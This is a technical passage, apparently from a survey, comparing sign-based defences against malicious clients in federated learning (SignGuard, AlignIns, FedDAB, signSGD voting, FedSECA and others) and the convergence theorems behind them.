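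The previous aggregate separates the groups more sharply than the other reference because averaging has already removed much of its noise. It also requires only 50 comparisons per round instead of 1,225. However, it does not exist in the first round, and it becomes less informative if the gradient changes direction quickly. An attack that got through in the previous round may also damage it. Even a reversed aggregate still works, since the reference only has to give honest and malicious clients different values. The damage is a problem when an attack has nearly cancelled the aggregate, because what remains is mostly noise and resembles neither group.

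An implementer of SignGuard-Dist has to rescale the distances, for example by dividing them by their median. Sign shares and cosines have fixed ranges, but distances depend on the size of the model and the stage of training, so without rescaling they may dominate the sign shares in the clustering or have no effect on it. Even after rescaling, the reversed gradient in the table is only about 12% farther from the other clients than an honest one is, so SignGuard-Dist would need a narrower bandwidth to detect it.

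### A version that behaves differently

Blades, a software package for simulating attacks on federated learning, has a collection of aggregation rules called FedLib, which includes a class named after SignGuard that cites the paper. The class uses two-cluster K-Means instead of the published algorithm's Mean-Shift, which brings back the decoy problem and the needless removal of honest clients. It also counts the signs of all coordinates instead of a random 10%, which takes more time but loses no information. It has no similarity or distance feature, though it can take the coordinate-wise median of the trusted set instead of the mean.

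The most important difference is the order of the steps. FedLib clips every update longer than M to length M, records the new length, and then applies the limits of 0.1 and 3. No update is longer than M by then, so apart from rounding errors the upper limit can never reject anything. In the seven-client round, FedLib would shorten F from 12 to 1.10 and accept it. K-Means would separate only G, and the result for the example parameter would be 0.011, the same as if F had never multiplied its reversed gradient. A benchmark that uses this class therefore tests a weaker filter than the one Xu and colleagues describe, at least against long updates with normal signs.

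An implementer also has to decide what to do if no client passes both filters, because computing the average would then require dividing by zero. FedLib returns a vector of zeros, which leaves the model unchanged for that round. Another hosted copy of the same class, Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.signguard*, instead passes an empty list to the averaging function.

With finite numbers, this version almost never leaves every client rejected by at least one filter. At least half the clients pass the length filter and at least half belong to the larger cluster, so the two sets can have no client in common only if each contains exactly half. The published algorithm uses Mean-Shift, whose largest cluster may contain far fewer than half the clients, so a fallback is more important there.

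A malicious client can also force the empty case. If one coordinate of its update is NaN (the floating-point code for "not a number"), the update's length is NaN, and so is the median of all lengths. Every comparison with NaN is false, so FedLib rejects every client and returns zeros. One client could stop training this way in every round, unless the surrounding software discards NaN values first. A server that runs any version of SignGuard should check that all updates are finite before it computes the median.

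### What has to hold

**Malicious clients must be a minority in each round.** Otherwise, they can choose the median length. Suppose six of ten clients send updates twenty times as long as the honest ones. M is then the length of the malicious updates, so the honest ones all fall below 0.1M and the server throws them out. Malicious clients can be a majority in a round even if they are a minority of the whole population. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, six or more are malicious in about 5% of rounds.

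**Honest clients must form the largest cluster.** This is a stronger condition than an honest majority. With non-IID data, 40 honest clients might split into five groups of eight with different sign shares. Ten malicious clients that all send the same vector would then form the largest cluster, and the server would average only their updates, even though four in five clients are honest. In a milder case, most honest clients stay together and the filter drops a few whose data are unusual, so the model learns little from data that no other client has.

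**The server must see every update separately**, so neither filter works with secure aggregation. Clients can't be asked to report their own sign shares, since a malicious client could lie. One possible solution is to compare the updates under encryption. In *MUDGUARD* (2022), several servers hold secret shares of the updates, pieces that reveal nothing individually, and jointly compute cosine similarities for clustering. *MUDGUARD* reduces each coordinate to its sign because a single bit suits the cryptographic operations, but reports that this makes the clustering less accurate. SignGuard has no such protocol, so its server must hold each client's gradient in readable form.

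**Updates are anonymous.** Xu and colleagues assume that the server cannot link an update to a particular client. SignGuard would work just as well if the server could identify clients. With anonymous updates, the server cannot exclude a client that it has caught in every earlier round. Anonymity also makes it harder to ensure that each client sends only one update. If a client can submit many copies, a minority of participants may send a majority of the updates.

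**The server keeps no history of the clients.** The filter would also work without this restriction, and records could help the server detect a client that shifts its sign share by an amount too small to stand out in one round but repeats the shift for a hundred rounds. SignGuard does not combine evidence about a client across rounds. The variant that uses the previous aggregate still meets the restriction, because the server stores only its own output. The clipping defence in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* uses slightly more history. It bases its limit on the median of all lengths received so far, so a single round with too many attackers has less effect on the limit. SignGuard's median uses only the current round, so it adjusts at once when gradients become shorter or longer during training.

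## Other ways to use signs without clean data

SignGuard's sign shares don't depend on which parameters the signs belong to, so a balanced update and its reverse have the same shares. Other methods can distinguish the two updates because they compare each parameter's sign with a reference, such as the sign that most clients sent for that parameter.

Some of these methods are detectors, which score each client and discard its whole update, or reduce its weight, if the score is unusual. Others are voting rules, which let clients vote on whether each parameter should rise or fall and limit any one client's effect on the result. If a detector rejects an honest client, the model learns nothing from that client's data in that round. A voting rule keeps the honest client's votes, but it usually keeps malicious clients' votes too, and these can decide a close vote.

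### A vote over four parameters

In this invented example, five clients send updates for a model with four parameters. Clients A to D are honest, and client E sends A's signs reversed.

| Client | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 | Positive share | Sign alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − | − | 50% | 100% |
| B | + | + | + | − | 75% | 75% |
| C | + | − | − | − | 25% | 75% |
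| D | + | + | − | + | 75% | 75% |
| E | − | − | + | + | 50% | 0% |
| Sum of signs | +3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | | |

Sign alignment is the share of parameters on which a client's sign matches the majority sign. Here the majority signs are (+, +, −, −). A and E have equal sign shares, but A matches the majority on every parameter and E on none.

E did not change the majority on any parameter, since the sums without it would be +4, +2, −2 and −2. But its votes cut the margin to one on three of the four parameters, which matters for some of the voting rules below.

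### FLAIR: reversals of the last global change

Sharma and others proposed FLAIR in 2023 as a defence against the attack by Fang and colleagues, which pushes the aggregate against the direction it would otherwise take. The reference is v, the aggregate update from the previous round. A client's flip score adds up the squares of the coordinates that point the opposite way:

Fᵢ = Σ gᵢⱼ², summed over the coordinates j where gᵢⱼ and vⱼ have opposite signs.

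The server uses these scores to maintain a reputation for each client, which determines the client's weight in the average.

The running example has 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and honest noise of 25‖μ‖², where μ is the mean gradient. If v is the average of 40 honest updates, an honest client's flip score is about 10‖μ‖². A client that sends −5.1μ scores about 24‖μ‖² and stands out. A LIE client with z = 0.3 scores only 0.7‖μ‖², because its vector is short and agrees with v about as often as an honest update does. The server therefore also has to treat unusually low scores as suspicious.

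Malicious clients in the current round can't change v, which is an advantage over a reference computed from the current updates. Otherwise v has the same weaknesses as in SignGuard-Sim, which can also use the previous aggregate as its reference.

### AlignIns: the signs of the largest coordinates

AlignIns is a detector for backdoors. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that length and overall direction reveal little about a backdoor, because the attacker also trains its model on the main task and so sends updates that resemble honest ones. Each round, the server does the following:

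1. For each coordinate j, find the majority sign pⱼ = sgn(Σᵢ sgn(gᵢⱼ)).
2. For each client, take the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, by default 30% of them, and compute the share on which the client's sign equals pⱼ.
3. Compute the cosine between each update and the current global model w.
4. Turn both numbers into scores by subtracting the median over all clients and dividing by the standard deviation. Reject a client if either score is above 1 or below −1.
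5. Clip the remaining updates to their median length and average them.

It matters that step 4 rejects clients whose sign alignment is too high as well as those whose alignment is too low. The table shows sign alignment over all coordinates in the running example when the ten malicious clients all send the same vector.

| Attack | Honest clients, positive share | Malicious clients, positive share | Honest clients, sign alignment | Malicious clients, sign alignment |
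|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE, z = 0.3 | 50% | 7% | 53% | 89% |
| −5.1μ | 50% | 50% | 48% | 71% |

The malicious clients agree with the majority sign more than the honest ones do, because they largely determine it. If a parameter's mean gradient is 0.2 standard deviations above zero, each honest client votes "positive" with a probability of only 58%. Forty honest clients then produce an average margin of about six votes, which ten negative votes are enough to overturn. A filter that trusted the best-aligned clients would keep the attackers. AlignIns can reject them for being unusually well aligned, as long as most honest clients have similar alignment scores.

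If honest clients' scores follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them fall outside the ±1 threshold on each test. With two independent tests, the server would reject about 53% of honest clients even when nobody is attacking. This did little harm in the IID tests, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging. It could do more harm with non-IID data.

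#### Do small coordinates make signs less useful?

AlignIns considers only large coordinates because Xu, Zhang and Hu think that the many unimportant parameters distort tests that count every sign, such as SignGuard. Their argument holds for honest clients. In the running example, an honest update matches the sign of the true mean on about 62% of the largest 30% of its coordinates and on about 51% of the smallest 30%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

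But in AlignIns, each client's own update determines which of its coordinates the sign check covers. A malicious client can put the majority's signs on 30% of its coordinates, make those slightly larger in magnitude than the others, and choose the other signs freely. If all coordinates have almost the same magnitude, the unchecked 70% carry about 70% of the update's squared length. AlignIns would then have to rely on its cosine test and on clipping.

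The experiments only partly support restricting the sign test to the largest coordinates. On non-IID CIFAR-10, with the cosine test but no clipping, the backdoor succeeded on 47% of triggered images when the sign test used the largest 30% of coordinates, 78% when it used the largest 50%, and 62% when it used the largest 70%. If small coordinates were the main problem, the backdoor should have succeeded most often at 70%.

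#### Results against fixed attacks

Xu, Zhang and Hu simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious. Each client trained for two passes over its data per round. The IID comparison used three attacks. BadNet puts a trigger on some of the training images and relabels them, the Distributed Backdoor Attack (DBA) splits the trigger among the malicious clients, and Neurotoxin restricts the malicious update to selected parameters. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's mean success rate on triggered images was 62% with plain averaging and 2.2% with AlignIns. The rate would have been 2.1% with an ideal filter that removed all the malicious clients and no others.

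Non-IID data separate the contributions of the components more clearly. These are the backdoor success rates under BadNet:

| Components in use | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine test | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both tests | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both tests and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

The sign test is enough when clients have similar data, but it is nearly useless when their data differ. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from clipping, which SignGuard also uses. The comparison has no row for clipping alone, so it doesn't show how much the two tests add to clipping.

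The full method also worked in a larger simulation where the server picked 20 of 100 clients at random each round. On non-IID data, the backdoor succeeded on 1.9% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 79.5%.

### FedDAB: adding each client's history

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, extend this approach. Their defence, FedDAB, from July 2026, uses the same scoring, thresholds and clipping as AlignIns, and again counts only each update's largest 30% of coordinates. It replaces the cosine with the global model by the average cosine with all other clients' updates. It also brings in the H previous rounds, three by default. The majority sign vector becomes

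Pᵗ = sgn(Σₖ sgn(gₖᵗ) + Pᵗ⁻¹ + … + Pᵗ⁻ᴴ),

and the server compares it with a sign vector for each client k that combines present and past:

pₖᵗ = sgn(sgn(gₖᵗ) + pₖᵗ⁻¹ + … + pₖᵗ⁻ᴴ).

The idea is that honest clients behave consistently, so their record is evidence. However, the second formula has a side effect that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. The server stores the combined vector pₖᵗ and reuses it in later rounds. Once a coordinate has had the same stored sign for three rounds, the current update is outvoted three to one and can never change it. Starting from an empty record, two equal signs in the first two rounds fix a coordinate permanently. Even if signs were coin flips, this would happen to half of all coordinates. A client that behaved honestly for the first few rounds would then keep a mostly honest sign record whatever it sent later, and its new updates would affect the sign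 score mainly by changing which coordinates count as large. Storing the raw signs of the last three updates would avoid this.

History also made little difference in the tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, the average backdoor success rate was 1.13% without history and 0.83% with it.

FedDAB also has honest clients add a term to their local loss that pulls their model's internal representation of each example towards the global model's and away from their previous model's. This makes honest updates more alike, so malicious ones are easier to spot. Because the term changes client training, an operator can't install FedDAB on the server alone.

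The CIFAR-100 tests with 30% malicious clients show how each part contributes. The rates are averages over four backdoor attacks and two degrees of non-IID data.

| Tests in use | Ordinary local training | With the added loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Average cosine and signs of all coordinates | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Average cosine and signs of the largest half | 1.2% | 0.8% |

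This is better evidence than AlignIns offers that small coordinates weaken a sign test. Under ordinary training, discarding the smaller half cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds. Going from half to 30% reduced it little further, since the complete method with 30% also had an attack success rate of 0.8%.

In the main comparison, with 20 clients and 30 to 50% of them malicious, FedDAB's lead was small. On CIFAR-10, its average backdoor success rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the next best method's. Zhang and colleagues took each measurement in the round with the highest accuracy on clean images, but a server without clean data could not identify that round. With more uneven data, FedDAB's average backdoor success rate stayed below 5.1% on all three image datasets.

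When 60% of clients were malicious, the average success rate was only 5 to 6% for the two attacks tested, and at 70% it was about 14%. These low rates are hard to explain, because a filter that compares clients with the median should fail once attackers control the median. Perhaps the malicious clients' scores were too spread out to form a single group, or the changed training resists these backdoors even without the filter. In either case, the low rates are not good evidence for the filter.

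### Majority vote with signSGD

The simplest voting rule uses nothing but signs. In signSGD with majority vote, each client sends the signs of its gradient and the server moves every parameter by the same fixed amount η in the direction the majority chose:

w ← w − η sgn(Σᵢ sgn(gᵢ)).

In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), clients send only the signs of their gradients, and the server takes a majority vote for each parameter. The main purpose is to save communication, since a sign takes one bit and an ordinary number takes 32. The method also adds robustness, because a client that multiplies its gradient by a million still has one vote per parameter. The server therefore doesn't need to filter gradients by length.

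They trained ResNet-50, an image network, on the ImageNet dataset with seven machines, some of which sent the reverse of their signs. The model still learned with three of the seven reversed, although training was slightly unstable until they lowered the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 they compared the vote with Multi-Krum, which tolerates at most two faulty machines in seven. With more than two, Multi-Krum failed completely, while the vote got worse gradually.

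The method assumes a weak attacker, which Bernstein and colleagues call blind because it must choose how to alter its gradient before seeing it. The attacker can multiply its gradient by any vector, so it can reverse or randomise the signs, but it can't coordinate with others on a vector built from the honest mean. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a model of network faults. Coordinated attackers can do much more damage when gradients are noisy. In the running example, the vote gives the wrong sign on about 19% of parameters when all 50 clients are honest, and on about 26% when ten of them reverse their own noisy gradients. If the same ten all send the reverse of the true mean, the figure is about 71%, so training moves the wrong way even though 80% of clients are honest.

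The vote also depends on the shape of the noise, which Bernstein and colleagues assume to be symmetric with a single peak. They give a counterexample in which a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative. They measured the noise for three weights of a network on CIFAR-10 and found it nearly symmetric. In federated learning, though, non-IID data can produce the same skew as the counterexample. If one client in ten holds all the examples of a rare class, it may need a large change to a parameter that the other nine would rather move slightly in the opposite direction. The other nine will always outvote it.

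### Robust Learning Rate: reversing the step where few agree

Majority voting doesn't stop backdoors. A parameter that matters for the trigger may matter little for the honest clients' data, so a few malicious votes can decide the sign of its update. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) tested sign voting against a backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, and the backdoor worked on every triggered image.

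Their defence, Robust Learning Rate, averages the full updates but uses the signs to choose the direction of each step. For a threshold θ, the learning rate for parameter j is

ηⱼ = η if |Σᵢ sgn(gᵢⱼ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise.

The server updates a parameter as usual when enough clients agree on the sign of its update, and otherwise moves it the opposite way to try to increase the loss along that parameter. The reasoning is that a backdoor needs changes that only the malicious clients push for, and these rarely reach the threshold θ. With f malicious clients among n, Ozdayi and colleagues say that θ can be anything from f + 1 to n − f, so the server needs a rough estimate of f.

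On Fashion-MNIST with IID data and θ = 4, the defence lowered the backdoor success rate from 100% to 0, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 40 and θ = 8, the backdoor rate fell from 88.6% to 9.0%. Without any attack, the model made the same mistake on 6.6% of these images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79.4% to 77.5%.

The defence slows training. If 40 clients voted at random on a parameter, their votes would miss a threshold of 8 about 73% of the time, so the server would reverse the updates to most parameters on which clients don't agree on a direction. The average updates to these parameters tend to be small, which limits the harm. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest training without the defence at first and switching it on when the model has nearly converged, which removed an existing backdoor in their tests.

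The rule also gives an untargeted attacker a new opportunity. In the five-client example, one client is malicious, so θ can range from 2 to 4. At θ = 2, the four honest clients alone would meet the threshold on every parameter. With E's votes, the sums are +3, +1, −1 and −1, so the server reverses the step on three of the four parameters. E's votes would not have changed the result under simple majority voting.

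Random selection of clients makes θ harder to choose. In their non-IID experiment, 10% of 3,383 clients were malicious and the server picked 1% of all clients each round, so each round included about three malicious clients on average. They set θ to 7. By chance, about 5% of rounds would include seven or more malicious clients, which is enough to reach the threshold wherever the honest votes are evenly split.

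Xu, Zhang and Hu compared AlignIns with Robust Learning Rate and reported that Robust Learning Rate classified an average of 35.93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly. But their six individual results for it average about 75%, so AlignIns's advantage is about 10 percentage points, not the nearly 50 they claim.

### SignSGD with Federated Defense: learning whom to believe

A client that always lies about a sign is as informative as one that always tells the truth, provided that the server knows which is which. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, use this to improve majority voting. They treat each client as a noisy channel that reports the true sign of the gradient with some error probability p. If the server knew p for every client and the errors were independent, the best decision would be a weighted vote with weights

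wᵢ = ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

A client that is wrong 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one that guesses at random gets 0, and one that is wrong 60% of the time gets −0.41. The server therefore counts the last client's votes as votes for the opposite sign instead of discarding them.

The server doesn't know the true signs, so it estimates pᵢ from how often the client disagreed with past vote results. All weights start at 1. During an initial phase, the server pools all parameters to get one estimate per client. After that, it keeps a separate estimate for each client and parameter, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

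Park and Lee tested 15 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Malicious clients flipped each gradient sign with probability r. When a minority of clients flipped every sign (r = 1), the method was almost as accurate as without an attack, while ordinary majority voting became much less accurate. The method failed when nine of the 15 clients were malicious. Random flipping (r = 0.5) did more damage than full reversal because the randomly flipped signs contain no information to recover. The model could still learn when 12 of the 15 clients flipped at random, since the other three provided the only consistent signal.

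The method works only if the first votes are mostly right. Park and Lee assume that attackers can't see honest clients' data, and in their tests the same clients were malicious throughout. In the running example, ten clients that all send the reverse of the true mean break the method. These clients match the first result on about 71% of parameters, while honest clients match it on about 48%, so the estimated weights are about 0.9 for the malicious clients and slightly negative for the honest ones. Later rounds would reinforce the error. The server must also recognise each client from one round to the next, which it can't do if updates are anonymous, as SignGuard assumes.

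### FedSECA: weighting clients by how well they agree

FedSECA also uses weighted votes but computes the weights from the current round alone. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, in *FedSECA*, a 2025 workshop paper, designed it for federations of fewer than 100 clients, such as hospitals, in which almost half the clients may be malicious and may know every honest update. For two clients k and l and d parameters, the sign concordance is

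ω(gₖ, gₗ) = (1/d) Σⱼ sgn(gₖⱼ) sgn(gₗⱼ),

which is positive if the two clients agree more often than they disagree. A client's concordance ratio is

ρₖ = max(0, (1/n) Σₗ sgn(ω(gₖ, gₗ))).

The server elects a sign for each parameter, sⱼ = sgn(Σₖ ρₖ sgn(gₖⱼ)), and then averages only the values that have this sign. In the five-client example, ρ is 0.6 for A, 0.2 each for B, C and D, and 0 for E. The margins on parameters 2, 3 and 4 grow from one vote in five to 0.8 out of a total weight of 1.2. E has no influence on the election, but the server still averages in any of its values that match the elected sign.

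These ratios can defeat the coordinated attack that breaks simple voting. In the running example, two honest clients agree on only about 51% of signs, but with a million independent coordinates, that small excess over half is reliable. An honest client and an attacker that sends the reverse of the mean agree on about 44%. Every honest client therefore gets ρ = 0.6 and every attacker gets 0. FedSECA first uses all the parameters to decide which clients belong together, whereas majority voting decides each parameter from 50 noisy votes.

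The same calculation shows that the ratios don't help against LIE. A LIE vector with z = 0.3 agrees with an honest update on about 52% of signs, so all 50 clients get ρ = 1 and the attackers vote with full weight.

Before averaging, FedSECA therefore also clips each update to the median length, limits each coordinate to the median size for that parameter, and keeps only the largest 10% of each client's coordinates. The preprint *FedSECA* (2024) measures what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data split among five clients and two malicious clients. The scores are F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. In the inner-product attack, malicious clients send the reverse of the average honest update, and in the scaling attack they enlarge their updates.

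| Version | LIE | Inner-product attack | Scaling | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Equal votes (ρ = 1 for all) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| All coordinates kept | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| No limits on length or size | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

These results fit the calculation. The concordance ratio is essential against the reversed-average attack but makes no difference against LIE, where discarding small coordinates provides the protection. Discarding them also lowers the score when there is no attack, from 0.87 when the server keeps all coordinates to 0.81 with the complete method.

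*FedSECA* also reports tests on satellite images with seven clients and skin-lesion images with six, again with two malicious clients. The method withstood every attack on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. On the skin lesions it converged to a lower accuracy than plain averaging, possibly because the small coordinates it discards matter for telling similar lesions apart. In a CIFAR-10 test with 64 clients, it still worked when 48% of them were malicious but failed above 50%. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, which makes the method impractical for thousands of phones.

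### What each method needs

| Method | What the server reads | Reference | Removes clients? | Needs history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGuard | Sign shares and lengths | Other clients' shares and lengths | Yes | No |
| FLAIR | Signs and sizes of reversed coordinates | Previous global change | No, lowers their weight | Yes |
| AlignIns | Signs of the largest coordinates, cosine, length | Majority signs and current model | Yes | No |
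| FedDAB | Signs of the largest coordinates, cosine, length | Majority signs, other updates | Yes | Yes, for each client |
| signSGD with majority vote | Signs only | None beyond the vote | No | No |
| Robust Learning Rate | Signs and average update | Fixed threshold of agreement | No | No |
| SignSGD with Federated Defense | Signs only | Results of past votes | No, may reverse their votes | Yes, for each client |
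| FedSECA | Signs and values | Signs of every other client | No, but may cancel their votes | Only for optional smoothing |

The methods also differ in whether the server must see individual updates. Majority voting needs only the sum of the clients' signs, and Robust Learning Rate needs that sum and the sum of the updates, so both could in principle work with secure aggregation. Each client would have to prove that every sign it submits is −1, 0 or +1, because otherwise a malicious client could submit 1,000 and win every vote. The other methods in the table compare or weight clients individually, so they would need more complex encrypted computation.

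## What the convergence theorems prove

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about how close training with SignGuard comes to a point where the loss stops falling. They measure closeness by the squared length of the loss gradient, averaged over all rounds. A value near zero means the model has nearly reached such a point, though not necessarily the best one.

### SignGuard's theorem

The loss F is the average of all n clients' expected losses, including those of the malicious clients. Client i's own loss is Fᵢ. The theorem has four conditions on the training problem:

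- Smoothness: when the model moves, ∇F changes by at most L times the distance.
- No bias: each honest client's gradient gᵢ equals ∇Fᵢ on average.
- Bounded noise: the expected value of ‖gᵢ − ∇Fᵢ‖² is at most σ².
- Bounded difference between clients: ‖∇Fᵢ − ∇F‖² is at most κ² for every client. With IID data κ is zero.

Let β be the malicious share of clients, and let δn be the largest number of malicious updates that get past the filter in any round. If the server uses a fixed learning rate η ≤ (2 − √δ − 2β)/(4L), then after T rounds

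average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F(w₀) − F\*)/(ηT) + 2LηΔ₁ + Δ₂,

where w₀ is the starting model, F\* is the lowest possible loss, and

Δ₁ = 4cδ(σ² + κ²) + 2b² + 2β²κ²/(1 − β)² + 2σ²/((1 − β)n)

Δ₂ = 4c√δ(σ² + κ²) + βκ²/(1 − β)².

The constants b and c describe the filter's quality. Longer training shrinks the first term of the bound and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second, but neither affects Δ₂.

### The filter's quality is an assumption

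The constants come from Assumption 2. Xu and colleagues take as given that at most δn malicious updates pass in each round, with δ < β < 0.5, that the variance of SignGuard's output ĝ is at most b², and that

(E‖ĝ − ḡ‖)² ≤ cδ · (largest expected squared distance between two honest gradients),

where ḡ is the average honest gradient. They call this reasonable because SignGuard clips long updates before averaging. They derive no values for b, c or δ, and the proof never uses signs or clusters. It would work equally well for any other filter that met the assumption. The theorem therefore gives the consequences of good filtering, and only experiments can show whether sign statistics deliver it.

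The condition δ < β excludes the case in the running example where ten of 50 clients send −5.1μ and the mean has balanced signs, because plain SignGuard accepts all ten.

Partial failures also make the bound very weak. In one of Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 20% of clients malicious, plain SignGuard accepted 39% of the sign-flipped gradients on average. That makes δ at least 0.078 and Δ₂ at least 1.1cσ², even with IID data. In the running example σ² is at least 25‖μ‖², so with c = 1 the bound allows a squared gradient 28 times the current one, and the theorem would hold even if the model never moved.

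When δ is zero, Assumption 2 requires ĝ to equal ḡ exactly, which is too strict. In the same tests, SignGuard blocked every LIE update but kept only 95% of the honest ones, and it clips some of those it keeps. With IID data, the lost updates matter little because they differ from the others only by noise. With non-IID data, the filter could keep dropping the same unusual clients, and Assumption 2 has no term for the resulting error.

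### The error that a perfect filter leaves

Suppose that the filter removes every malicious update and averages all the honest ones. Δ₂ is then βκ²/(1 − β)², which is still positive with non-IID data. The reason is that F includes the malicious clients' data, and the server loses those data when it rejects their updates. Lemma 1 bounds the effect on a single round:

E‖ḡ − ∇F‖² ≤ β²κ²/(1 − β)² + σ²/((1 − β)n).

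The second term is ordinary noise. The first arises because the differences ∇Fᵢ − ∇F add up to zero over all clients. If ten of 50 clients differ from ∇F by κ in the same direction, the other 40 must differ by κ/4 on average in the opposite direction. Squaring κ/4 gives 0.0625κ², the lemma's value at β = 0.2.

| Malicious clients | Coefficient of κ² in Lemma 1 | Coefficient of κ² in Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
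| 10% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 1.11 |

The coefficient in Δ₂ is larger by a factor of 1/β because Xu and colleagues' proof bounds a product of two lengths by a weighted sum of their squares, with β as the weight. Equal weights would give roughly the lemma's coefficient for small learning rates.

The larger coefficient gives an oddly loose bound. By the fourth condition, an honest client that trained alone until its own gradient vanished would reach a model with ‖∇F‖² ≤ κ². When more than 38% of clients are malicious, the theorem's guarantee for a federation with a perfect filter is weaker than this bound for a single client. With the lemma's coefficient, the federation has the stronger guarantee as long as attackers are a minority.

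Whether this error matters depends on who the attackers are. If a hospital's server is compromised, removing the hospital also removes patient records that would have improved the model. Fake accounts have no such data, and an operator who counts only honest clients' losses would not consider removing them an error.

### What a filter without client records cannot do

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a limit on algorithms that treat clients interchangeably. They call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the clients, differently in each round, does not change its output. Every rule that uses only the current round has this property.

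In the notation used here, take any permutation-invariant algorithm, any malicious share β, and enough clients that βn ≥ 4(1 + log t). Then there is a problem with IID data, noise variance of at most σ² and a bowl-shaped loss with curvature at least λ, on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

βσ²/λ.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. In a version with 50 clients and a single parameter w, every client in the first situation is honest. Each sends λw in 29 rounds out of 30, on average, and λw − 5.5σ in the other. These rare values are genuine information, and they put the minimum at w = 0.18σ/λ. In the second situation, 40 honest clients always send λw, so the minimum is at zero, and ten malicious clients together send the rare values as often as 50 honest clients would have. A filter that discards the rare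 values is therefore correct only in the second situation.

A server that records what each client sends could tell the two situations apart. After 300 rounds, every client in the first situation has sent about ten rare values. In the second, each malicious client has sent about 50 and the honest clients have sent none.

The theorem's condition on n is stricter than this example needs. With ten malicious clients, the theorem covers only four rounds, and covering 10,000 rounds would require 41 malicious clients. But the imitation fails only if more than ten rare values are due in one round, and the probability of that is below one in a million. The same argument therefore works for 50 clients over any ordinary training run.

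SignGuard is permutation-invariant, as any method must be if its server receives only plain gradients and cannot link them to clients. SignGuard-Sim is also permutation-invariant when it uses the previous aggregate, because shuffling the clients does not change that aggregate. The limit on permutation-invariant methods applies to both, and to AlignIns, majority voting and Robust Learning Rate, but not to FedDAB or SignSGD with Federated Defense, which keep a record for each client.

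This result implies that no permutation-invariant filter can satisfy Assumption 2 with δ = 0 against every attacker. If one could, SignGuard's theorem would give exact convergence on IID data, which Karimireddy and colleagues proved impossible for such filters. Because the result concerns the worst case, it does not show that SignGuard fails on photographs.

### What different data make impossible for any method

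*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, also by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), covers non-IID data. It defines f as the average loss of the honest clients only, and lets ζ² bound the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and ∇f. It proves that for any optimization algorithm there are n loss functions, at least (1 − β)n of them honest, for which the expected excess loss is at least a constant times βζ²/λ and the expected squared gradient norm is at least a constant times βζ². These bounds hold regardless of how many rounds the algorithm runs or how much information the server keeps about each client.

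Suppose 40 clients have data best fit by w = 0 and ten have data best fit by w = 1, with equally curved losses. If all are honest, the best compromise is 0.2. If the ten are malicious and only pretend to have such data, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both cases, so whatever value it picks is off by at least 0.1 in one case. Records of past updates don't help because an honest client with unusual data is as consistent over time as an attacker.

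This floor applies to every method, including SignGuard, and remains even if the malicious clients' data are useless. It is separate from the floor in SignGuard's theorem, which comes from losing those data.

Models large enough to fit every honest client's data at once are an exception, because all honest gradients vanish at the same point. For these models, Karimireddy and colleagues replace the bound ζ² with B²‖∇f‖², which shrinks as training proceeds. They prove convergence with no remaining error if B² < 1/(60cβ), where c now measures the quality of the aggregation rule (smaller is better). With c = 1 and 20% malicious clients, honest gradients may typically differ from their mean by at most 29% of its length. The proven values of c are far larger, which makes the condition stricter. For repeated clipping around an estimated centre, *Learning from History* gives an unoptimised value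 of c = 4000. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that large models help than as a guarantee for any particular system.

### Client momentum

The usual answer to the first limit is to have each client send a running average of its gradients, called client momentum:

m ← (1 − α)m + αg.

Client momentum averages gradients over roughly the last 1/α rounds, so honest noise largely cancels, while a shift that attackers repeat in every round does not. For IID data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that client momentum with a robust aggregation rule reduces the average squared gradient to the order of √(σ²(1/n + β)/T), which goes to zero as T grows. Their proof also needs a bound on the aggregation error. Xu and colleagues only assume such a bound, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove it for their clipping rule with up to 10% malicious clients.

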